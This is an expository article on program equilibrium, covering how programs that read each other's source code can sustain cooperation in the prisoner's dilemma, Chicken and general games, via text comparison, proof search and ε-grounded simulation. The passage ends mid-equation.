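# Programs that read each other's source code: from the prisoner's dilemma to arbitrary games

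## Games played by programs that can read each other

A program game is a game in which players delegate their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. The study of these games began with a narrow result about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by refusing. If the two submit programs that inspect each other, mutual cooperation becomes stable, even though they meet only once and nobody enforces a contract. Most situations differ from the prisoner's dilemma because they involve more people, more options, or several good outcomes over which the parties disagree. Researchers have only partly settled the harder question of how much of the result holds in those situations.

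### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. The story is dispensable. Suppose that two players start with 1 unit each, and that each can give the other 3 units at a cost of 1. To give is to cooperate (C), to keep is to defect (D). If both give, both end with 3. If neither does, both stay at 1. A player who gives and receives nothing ends with 0, while the other has 4. These are the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses (player 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

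| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table describes a game in normal form, which consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function *u* for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions. Game theorists judge a mixed strategy by its expected payoff. If player 2 cooperates with probability *q*, player 1's expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 3*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *q* is, so D strictly dominates C.

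A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the rest keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no available alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the four, since both players would do better at (3, 3) than at (1, 1). The two lopsided outcomes are efficient because any change that helps the player with 0 hurts the player with 4, so efficiency alone does not single out mutual cooperation.

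What rules out the lopsided outcomes is the minimax value: the payoff a player can still secure when all the others act to hold that player down. For player 1 it is the minimum, over everything player 2 might do, of the best payoff with which player 1 can respond. In the dilemma the worst that player 2 can do is defect, the best response is to defect as well, and the value is 1. Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least their minimax value. Mutual cooperation passes this test and so does mutual defection, but nobody need put up with 0. (In other games the harshest punishment may be a mixed strategy, because a player who can foresee the exact action can often dodge it.)

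Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting: mutual defection is the only equilibrium, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1, and, most powerfully, defecting dominates cooperating. Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't change this, although cooperation can become an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain. Anatol Rapoport had argued for cooperation in 1966. He reasoned that two fully rational players with the same information must reach the same conclusion, so each is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and should cooperate. Howard found this argument unusual and did not want to address free will and backwards causation to assess it, so he built a model with computer programs as the players. Each player knows the other's program and need not know that the other is rational. The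 idea came from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads.

### The program game

Take any normal-form game and call it the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program. Each program receives the source code of the others as input and outputs an action, or a mixed strategy, for the base game, and the players then collect the base-game payoffs of whatever the programs have chosen. With two players who submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1 receives

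*u*₁( *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁) ),

where *p*₁(*p*₂) is the action that *p*₁ outputs after reading *p*₂. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the matching solution concept its name. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others stay fixed.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, and the only new element is what "stay fixed" means. In the base game, a player considering a change of strategy takes the other player's action as given. In the program game, only the other player's *text* is given, and it may produce a different action when run on the new program. The dominance argument therefore no longer holds. A program that always defects earns 1 more than a program that always cooperates if the opponent ignores its input, but it may earn much less if the opponent reads its source code.

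Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every Nash equilibrium in unrandomised actions carries over to the program game, since the players can submit programs that ignore what they read and play the equilibrium actions. Two programs that always defect are therefore a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

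The definition also assumes that every program returns an answer, but programs can run forever. The obvious way to use an opponent's code is to simulate it and respond to what it does, and Howard pointed out that two programs that do this to each other fall into an infinite regress. He proposed a time limit. Tennenholtz restricts the players to a language without loops, so every program halts. Oesterheld's 2022 note allows the alternative of assigning a default action, such as defection, to a program that never finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) allows randomising programs and requires only that they halt against each other with probability 1. It also restricts the permitted programs so that none can fail to halt for strategic reasons, because without some such rule a player might escape an unwelcome result by submitting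 a program that hangs.

Tennenholtz was thinking of internet software. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use, and each would like to keep their own closed while the other opens theirs. Cooper and colleagues add smart contracts, AI agents whose code others can inspect, and institutions with transparent rules. Duclaux and colleagues also count company bylaws and constitutions as programs. The model heavily idealises all these cases because it assumes that the visible code is complete and is the code that will actually run.

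### Comparing, proving, simulating

The oldest cooperative program compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single character, the opponent's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium whose outcome is mutual cooperation.

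Several people found the construction independently. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to four works: an unpublished 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee, Howard's article, a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein, and Tennenholtz's paper. Howard learned of McAfee's result only as his own article was going to press. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it, which is fair to both but omits McAfee.

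CliqueBot can compare the opponent's text with its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard wrote the program in two parts, a set of instructions and then the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The quoted passage is data, so it needs no further copy within it. Howard printed a working version in BASIC. Programmers now call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, and most authors avoid the need for this construction by assuming that every program has access to its own code.

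CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against copies of itself whose source code differs only trivially. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with a different comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces would also cause defection, and that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against nearly identical programs of other types.

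FairBot responds to the opponent's behaviour rather than the text of its code. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Provided that the proof system proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can get more than 3. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem from mathematical logic, in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues reproduce. The two programs can have different source code and even be written in different programming languages. A FairBot that runs on a real computer has to limit the length of the proofs it considers, but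 the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

Simulation also works if something stops the regress. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, the grounding probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the result. When two of these ε-grounded bots meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that, so both players cooperate. A player who switches to constant defection still meets unconditional cooperation with probability ε, but does not gain overall so long as ε is at most 2/3 in the game above. The opponent's code can be opaque, since the bot only has to run it. Cooper and colleagues see this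 as the method's practical advantage over proof, which may be impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network.

### What makes the dilemma easy

All of these programs exploit features of the prisoner's dilemma that are easy to overlook because they are so convenient.

The rule "do what the other does" makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma only because both players choose from the same two actions. When a buyer names a price and a seller chooses a quality, neither can copy the other. A program for such a game needs a target profile, which is a combination of actions, one for each player. Someone has to write this profile into the program, which then plays its own part provided the others play theirs.

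There are also just two players, so if one deviates, the other knows who did it. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 1 may not know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 units to everybody, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, or move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or the reverse. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 1's punishment reduces player 2's payoff from 11 to 8, which is still more than 6. If player 3 defects as well, the punishment leaves player 2 with 5. But then players 2 and 3 are both defecting, and player 1 has to know which of them is punishing the other. If player 1 takes the units from player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11 again.

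Players must also choose which outcome to aim for. The prisoner's dilemma has many efficient outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5, and no other outcome is better for both. Nobody proposes this as the meaning of cooperation, because the players' positions are identical and (3, 3) is symmetric. Few games have such an obvious choice. Suppose two people each choose between two meeting places, with payoffs of 2 and 1 if they meet at the first, 1 and 2 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. Both meetings are efficient, but each person prefers a different one.

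Last, punishing an opponent who defects in the prisoner's dilemma does not lower the punisher's own payoff. Defection holds the opponent down to 1, and it is also the best response to defection. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other, punishment does hurt the punisher. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. To punish a driver who will not swerve, the other must also go straight, and gets 0 instead of the 1 from swerving. The crash never happens in equilibrium, so the punisher takes this loss only if one player submits a program that the other did not expect.

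In the prisoner's dilemma, one short program solves all of these problems at once. In other games the problems are separate, and solving one may not help with the next. Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which extends the CliqueBot construction to any finite game, shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be sustained, even when deviations take many forms and punishers may not know whom to punish. It doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will choose, and this question matters more as the range gets wider. Separately written programs may also fail to agree on an outcome. Suppose two people in the meeting game each submit a CliqueBot-like program with their own favourite place as the target. Either program would be part of an equilibrium if both players submitted it, but because the two texts differ, each program treats the other as a deviator.

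## What the folk theorem promises in any game

Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers every finite base game, with any number of players. Tennenholtz proved that a list of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible here means feasible without correlation: there must be a mixed strategy for each player such that, when all of them randomise independently, their expected payoffs are exactly those on the list. To be individually rational, the list must give each player *i* at least the minimax value, which for any number of players is

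*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of ( max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ),

where *a*ᵢ is an action of player *i* and *s*₋ᵢ is a combination of independent mixed strategies for everybody else.

The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where game theorists knew long before anyone published a proof that players who play repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome satisfying these conditions. In a repeated game, the other players punish a deviation in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs can punish a deviation in that round because they read each other's code before they act.

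### The proof

Tennenholtz writes a single program for every player to submit. It opens with a table of mixed strategies. The entry X(*i*, *i*) is player *i*'s part of the target profile, and the entry X(*i*, *j*) is player *j*'s part in holding player *i* down to *v*ᵢ. The program then compares each other player's text with its own, in numerical order. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing the player whose text differs, and stops. If every text matches, it plays its part of the target profile. The variable MY INDEX holds the number of the player for whom the program is acting, so a buyer and a seller can submit identical texts that do different things.

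If everyone submits this program, every comparison succeeds and the players get the target payoffs. If player *i* alone submits something else, all the other programs find the mismatch at *i* and together play the combination that holds *i* to *v*ᵢ. Player *i*'s target payoff is at least *v*ᵢ, so switching gains nothing. Comparing text also solves the problem in the three-player game, where player 1 could not tell whether player 3 was defecting or punishing player 2. Player 3's text stays the same when it punishes player 2, so player 1's program does not mistake the punishment for a defection.

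Tennenholtz does not spell out the converse, that every equilibrium payoff is feasible and individually rational, but the proof is short. Each program outputs a mixed strategy and the draws are independent, so any payoffs they produce are feasible without correlation. In his programming language, a program can test whether two texts are equal but can learn nothing else from them. The other programs therefore respond in the same way to every new text that player *i* might write. Player *i* can work out this response and write a new program that plays the best action against it, which earns at least *v*ᵢ, so no equilibrium can give player *i* less than that.

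In a richer language, the converse still holds for two players, because each has a mixed strategy that guarantees the minimax value whatever the other does. It can fail with three or more players. If the other players' programs can parse a deviator's code, they can read its mixing probabilities and each pick the action that harms it most in response. This may push the deviator's payoff below the lowest level they could hold it to by randomising independently.

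The folk theorem depends on programs detecting deviations. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in two-player games, if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes, then equilibria in deterministic programs produce only the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the base game.

### Chicken

In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose driver 2 goes straight with probability *q*. Driver 1 then expects 3 − 2*q* from swerving and 4 − 4*q* from going straight. Going straight is better when *q* is below 1/2, and it pays more than 2. Above 1/2, swerving is better, and its payoff falls from 2 to 1 as *q* rises to 1. The harshest punishment is therefore to go straight for certain, and each driver's minimax value is 1.

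To sustain mutual swerving, both drivers submit the same program, which swerves if the other program's text matches its own and goes straight otherwise. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who goes straight, and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

The same program works with a worse target. Suppose each driver's part is to swerve with probability 1/2. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and each driver expects (3 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. This is more than 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium, although both drivers would prefer mutual swerving, which gives each of them 3. Neither can get there alone, because if one driver switches to the program for mutual swerving, both programs detect the mismatch and the two cars crash.

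Mixing half and half is an equilibrium of Chicken even without programs, but the theorem also allows outcomes that are not equilibria without them. Suppose each driver is to go straight with probability 3/4. They crash with probability 9/16, and each has an expected payoff of 1.125. Without programs, either driver could raise this to 1.5 by swerving, but with programs, a driver who tries this gets at most 1. The outcome (4, 1) also qualifies, since the driver who swerves gets exactly the minimax value, though a driver might also obtain that outcome by submitting a program that goes straight whatever it reads.

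### What correlation adds

Tennenholtz noted that his result does not extend to mixtures of outcomes that the players could reach only by coordinating their randomness. In Chicken this costs nothing, because drivers who randomise independently can reach every average payoff that a shared random signal would make available. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example where the restriction does matter. Two players each choose to fight or to relinquish. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. When each fights with probability *p*, each expects

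2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*²,

which is at most 3⅛, at *p* = 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, each would expect 5.

A coin toss alone would not be enough, because fighting dominates relinquishing and a player who lost the toss would fight anyway. The players also need a way to bind themselves to the result. Kalai and colleagues provide both the draw and the binding with a space of commitment devices, which are like programs except that each outputs a definite action. Each player submits a description of the intended probability distribution over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part, and use the remainder to pick the outcome. In the fighting game, a remainder below 1/2 might mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If the players submit 0.7 and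 0.6, the remainder is 0.3, so player 1 fights. A player who chooses the number uniformly at random makes the remainder uniform too, whatever the other player submits, so if both do this, neither can bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, both devices play the fallback actions, which the players have drawn in advance from their minimax strategies.

The loser of this lottery gets 0, although fighting would have guaranteed 2. Individual rationality constrains only the payoffs players expect when they submit their devices, and a player who then loses the lottery can no longer withdraw.

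Kalai and colleagues use this construction to prove the commitment folk theorem: in any finite two-player game, a single space of devices has an equilibrium for every pair of payoffs that is individually rational and feasible with correlation. The space is voluntary, meaning that either player can play the base game without committing. It contains infinitely many devices, but a finite number is enough if the intended probabilities are all multiples of some fraction 1/*n*. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, if the payoffs give no player a reason to misrepresent what they know.

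Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but each player picks one program for certain, whereas in the commitment model the devices are deterministic and the players randomise over which one to submit. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, observes that the same technique would give Tennenholtz's model correlated payoffs if the players could randomise over programs. Fortnow's own model allows arbitrary programs and reduces each player's payoff slightly with every step of computation. Players can still get as close as they like to the correlated payoffs in most two-player games. The exceptions include a game in which player 1 can never earn more than the minimax value. Player 1 then has nothing to lose from punishment, and does better by saving the time it would take to compare the programs.

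Kalai and colleagues point out that with more than two players, the punishers can use the same kind of joint lottery to correlate their punishment. This can lower the deviator's minimax value and so enlarge the set of individually rational payoffs.

### Finding punishments and paying for them

The theorem shows only that a suitable table of punishments exists, so someone still has to compute the entries. This is easy with two players, because holding down one player's payoff is a zero-sum game between punisher and punished. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that with three players, even closely approximating the minimax value is NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would therefore give efficient methods for a large class of other problems. Nobody has found such methods, and most computer scientists doubt that they exist.

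The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network of *n* points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. It turns this problem into a game in which players 1 and 2 try to punish player 3. The punishers each name a point and a colour, then player 3 picks one of the punishers and guesses which point that player named. Player 3 wins 1 if the guess is correct or if the punishers contradict each other, either by giving one point two colours or by giving two linked points the same colour. If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can both follow it, choose their points at random, and hold player 3 to an expected payoff of 1/*n*. If none exists, they must sometimes contradict each other or favour some point that player 3 can guess, so player 3 can get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). Computing the minimax value precisely enough to tell these cases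 apart would therefore show whether the network can be coloured.

Often this does not matter, as Borgs and colleagues acknowledge for repeated games. A punishment only has to leave the deviator no better off than the target does, so it need not be the harshest available. If the players know a Nash equilibrium of the base game that is worse for everyone than the target, their programs can play that equilibrium as the punishment. But Borgs and colleagues also construct games in which no milder punishment is enough. They take a two-player game and add a third player, who picks one of the original two, proposes a different action for that player, and collects from them whatever the change would have gained. All three minimax values are 0, and the other two players can hold the third to 0 only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which is believed to be intractable to find in general.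 The proof concerns repeated games, but the difficulty carries over to programs that only compare texts, since their response to an unfamiliar third program would have to be such an equilibrium. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) disputes the pessimistic conclusion for repeated games, and argues that it changes if the players themselves have limited computing power.

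Tennenholtz also defines a punishment only by its effect on the deviator, so the table may contain actions that are ruinous for the punisher, like the crash in Chicken. In a repeated game, such a threat may not be credible, because a player whose turn it is to punish may prefer not to do it. A program can't be changed once it is submitted, so the equilibrium doesn't have this problem. But when programs compare texts, players can trigger the punishment by accident.

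### The same program in different words

The general program is as sensitive to trivial differences as CliqueBot, and two versions of it can differ in many more ways. Programmers have to name the variables, order the table, round the probabilities, and choose among equally harsh punishments. Even if two programmers agree on the target profile and every punishment, their source code can still differ. Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria extremely fragile for this reason.

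The harm from a mismatch depends on the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1, the same as they would have got without programs. In Chicken, both drivers go straight and get 0, less than either could have secured by swerving. If a crash instead gave each driver −100, the minimax value would still be 1, because a driver who knows that the other will go straight can swerve. Mutual swerving would still be an equilibrium outcome under the theorem, but renaming a variable in one program would be enough to make both drivers crash and get −100.

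In games with more players, the players who lose out may not be the ones whose texts are unusual. Suppose the three players in the game with two potential defectors all aim for 6 each, but submit three slightly different texts. Players 2 and 3 check player 1 first, find a mismatch, and defect as punishment. Player 1 checks player 2 first and punishes player 2. The payoffs are 0, 5 and 11, so player 3 gains even though nobody meant to trigger a punishment.

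An analogy from Kalai and colleagues makes the requirement of identical texts seem less strange. A buyer and a seller visit an estate agent who keeps a large stock of contracts, and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but in practice they talk first, and even a non-binding conversation is usually enough. Programmers who can talk can likewise share a file, though the theorem does not determine which one. For the two drivers, the stock includes a contract that gives each of them 3 and another under which they crash more than half the time. Once both have signed either contract, neither gains by backing out alone.

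## Simulating one opponent

Renamed variables and extra spaces would not matter if each program responded to the other's behavior instead of its text. The most direct way to find out what a program does is to run it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this suggests a program that just runs the opponent's code, with its own source code as the input, and returns the resulting action. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Against a copy of itself, each simulation starts another, which is the infinite regress that Howard noticed.

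In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that the naive program works if the players submit their programs in turn. If player 2 knows that player 1 has already submitted the naive program, player 2 can only choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and will pick cooperation.

### Stopping the regress

The ε-grounded bot of Oesterheld puts a random exit in front of the simulation:

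```
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
return opponent(this program)
```

Suppose both players submit this bot with the same ε. Player 1's program starts a chain of exactly *k* simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, and of *k* or more with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The expected number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. Every chain ends in cooperation, so both programs cooperate, and ε affects only how long they run. Player 2's program draws its own random numbers, so its chain will usually differ in length from player 1's.

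The two players can use different values of ε. Oesterheld's 2022 note states that two such bots cooperate and form an equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. A bot with ε = 0 is the naive simulator, which still halts against an opponent that will eventually end the chain of simulations.

### How large ε can be

The limit of 2/3 comes from comparing what a defector saves with what a defector loses. Let player 2 submit the bot and let player 1 submit some other program, which defects with probability *q* when it runs on the bot. Player 1 saves the cost of 1 with probability *q*. The bot runs player 1's program with probability 1 − ε and then copies a defection with probability *q*, so player 1 misses the gift of 3 with probability (1 − ε)*q*. Compared with mutual cooperation, player 1's payoff changes by

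*q* − 3(1 − ε)*q* = (3ε − 2)*q*,

which is zero or less whenever ε is at most 2/3. At ε = 0.1, a constant defector gets 1.3 instead of 3. At exactly 2/3, the defector breaks even.

This calculation covers every program that player 1 might write. The bot simulates player 1's program with the same input that the program receives in the real game, so the program defects with the same probability in both. The argument would fail if the program had a way to detect the simulation, such as a clock or a count of the calls in progress, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

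If the gift is worth *b* to the receiver and costs the giver *c*, the same reasoning gives ε ≤ 1 − *c*/*b*. At that limit the bots run *c*/(*b* − *c*) simulations on average, and a smaller ε means more simulations. If giving costs 1, the average at the limit is half a simulation when the gift is worth 3 and 10 simulations when it is worth 1.1. Cooperation therefore takes more computing when there is less to gain from it.

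The ε-grounded bot also has to respond to rare defections, and a small change to its rule can stop it from doing so. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which predicts how likely the opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with a probability greater by ε. NicerBot is not a best response to itself. Its probability of cooperating reaches 1 when the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so the opponent can defect with probability ε without making NicerBot less likely to cooperate. The ε-grounded bot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p* against an opponent that cooperates with probability *p*, so any reduction in *p* makes it less likely to cooperate.

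### Tit for tat in a single round

The bot resembles tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld turned the resemblance into a general method for two-player games. The programmer chooses an opening move and a policy π, which assigns a response, possibly a random one, to each action the opponent might take:

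```
with probability ε:
    return the opening move
a = opponent(this program)
return π(a)
```

Two programs of this kind reproduce a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The innermost copy acts without observing any earlier action, like a player in round 1. The copy that simulated it observes one action, which corresponds to round 2, and so on up to the program whose action counts, which corresponds to the last round. Cooper and colleagues explain that a simulated program, like a player in a repeated game with a random end, cannot determine how many rounds come after its own.

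The condition on ε has the same meaning in both settings. A player who defects once against tit for tat gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, which occurs with probability 1 − ε. A strategy's weaknesses also carry over. A constant defector beats tit for tat only in round 1, by 4 to 0. Against the bot, the expected payoffs are 1 + 3ε for the defector and 1 − ε for the bot's owner. The gap is 4ε, which is the round-1 gap of 4 multiplied by the probability ε that the bot is in round 1.

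Since π need not copy the opponent's action, the method also works when the players have different actions. A buyer's program can pay the agreed price if the simulated seller delivers the agreed quality, and refuse otherwise. The programmer can choose how the program responds when the simulated opponent behaves badly. In the interview, Filan suggested either punishing the opponent or choosing an action that is tolerable whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld added that in games with degrees of cooperation, the program could be slightly more cooperative than the opponent, so that successive rounds move towards a good outcome.

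### Chicken

In Chicken, where a crash gives both drivers 0, suppose each driver submits a program that swerves with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Both drivers swerve and get 3, even if the programs are worded differently or use different values of ε. If the programs compared texts instead, a mismatch would lead the drivers to crash.

Now let one driver go straight with probability *q*. The bot goes straight with probability *r* = (1 − ε)*q*, and the deviating driver expects 3 + *q* − 2*r* − 2*qr*. The change from mutual swerving is

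(2ε − 1)*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q*²,

which is never positive if ε is at most 1/2. For slightly larger values, always going straight is still a mistake but doing it occasionally is not. At ε = 0.6, a driver who always goes straight gets 2.4, while one who goes straight one time in eight gets 3.0125. The bot punishes what it saw in the simulation, and the real program draws again, so a driver who rarely goes straight will usually be swerving when the punishment comes.

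Copying the opponent's simulated move punishes more harshly than necessary, so π can be milder. With ε = 0.1, the program can respond to a simulated "straight" by going straight only 60% of the time and still make every deviation unprofitable. Against a driver who always goes straight, this milder program crashes 54% of the time instead of 90%, which raises its owner's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.46. The other driver's expected payoff is 1.84, still well below 3.

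Chicken also shows a limit of the comparison with repeated play. Suppose driver 1's program opens by going straight, driver 2's opens by swerving, and both copy what they see. In the repeated game, the drivers would take turns going straight, never crash, and average about 2.5 each when ε is small. In the program game, each program ends its chain of simulations at its own random depth, so their moves usually correspond to different rounds of the repeated game. Each goes straight about half the time, independently of the other, so they crash in about a quarter of all games and each expects only about 2.

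Nothing similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same two openings lead to about 2 each in both settings. There, a player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's, so it does not matter which actions coincide. Cooper and colleagues find no simple general relation between payoffs in the two settings when programs randomise separately, but they do find one for games whose payoffs add up in this way. (A shared source of random numbers would keep the programs in the same round.)

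### Advantages and costs

A program of this kind needs no proofs, and it treats any two programs the same if they behave the same. This robustness is an informal property, however. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the later work with Cooper and Conitzer thought it strange that no solution concept captured the idea. The formal result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which CliqueBot also achieves.

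*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a flawed shortcut for avoiding long chains of simulation. The proposed program runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. Against an ε-grounded bot, this takes only two nested calls. But an opponent can detect the test by first running the program it faces with no input. The unconditional cooperator still returns its action, while the proposed program fails with an error because it has no opponent to examine. The opponent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so it passes the test and then exploits the proposed program. The ε-grounded bot avoids this by running the opponent on the bot's own code, which makes the test identical to the real game.

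A second attempt in the same post is a program that edits its opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the editing program with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited code could still defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other because neither contains a simulation to replace, so neither can establish that the other will cooperate.

Nested simulation takes time. The forum post describes an opponent that simulates for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It may therefore defect against an ε-grounded bot that it would otherwise have cooperated with. If the time limit allows 20 simulations, a chain with ε = 0.01 will exceed it about 81% of the time, and one with ε = 0.2 less than 1% of the time. Filan objected that the back-and-forth simulation produces no new information. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler could recognise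 when both programs are of this kind, draw the depth directly from its known distribution, and apply the two policies that many times. If both bots open with cooperation and copy, the compiler could skip those steps too, because the result is always cooperation.

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the bot move more often without simulating its opponent. Against a constant defector in the dilemma, the bot's owner loses 1 each time this happens, so the expected loss is ε. At ε = 0.01 the loss is negligible, but the chain averages 99 simulations when two bots meet. At ε = 0.2 the average falls to 4 and the loss rises to 0.2.

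The exit also has to be truly random. Oesterheld's 2022 note models the bot as a deterministic program that reads a string of random bits and, for ε = 1/8, cooperates at once if the first three are all 0. Each simulated copy needs fresh bits. If every copy read the same string, then whenever the first one simulated its opponent, all the others would too, and the chain of simulations would never end. The bits must also be unpredictable. An opponent that could predict the bot's first draw would defect only when the bot was about to cooperate without simulating, and would never be punished for it.

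The bot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, and gets 3 where defection would have earned 4. Filan considered this a clear defect, but Oesterheld was less sure. A sophisticated opponent might choose at random from a series of programs, where the first cooperates unconditionally and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Oesterheld accepted that this is a poor reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, or with a careless entry in a tournament. But a simulating program cannot easily distinguish these cases by checking how the opponent would respond if it defected, because the opponent responds to the program's code, and it is unclear which altered version of that code to use in the check.

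### What one simulation leaves out

In a game with two actions, the strategy consists of three probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening, one after seeing cooperation, and one after seeing defection. Tit for tat and more forgiving versions of it have this form. With ε = 0.1, the bot can overlook up to 63% of the defections it sees and cooperation will still be stable in the dilemma. Grim trigger does not have this form, because it defects for ever after a single defection and so needs the whole history. Neither does win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise.

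To learn its own last move, the program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent. Each call would then lead to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the simulations could multiply forever. The same problem arises when a program simulates two opponents.

A bot that sees only a single simulated action also cannot enforce a mixed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Player 1's bot would have to cooperate whether it saw player 2 cooperate or defect in simulation. Player 2 would then do better to defect every time and collect 4.

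## Simulating several opponents at once

In a three-player game, each program has two opponents to check. The obvious extension of the ε-grounded bot acts immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. Cooper and colleagues show that for small ε this program usually runs forever, and they build another that can simulate any number of opponents and still halt.

### Why the simulations multiply

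Suppose all three players submit the extended bot. At ε = 0.1, the expected number of simulations grows by a factor of 2(1 − ε) = 1.8 at every level. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the nested simulations go no deeper than *t* levels. Then *f*(0) = ε, because the program has to act at once, and

*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε) *f*(*t* − 1)²,

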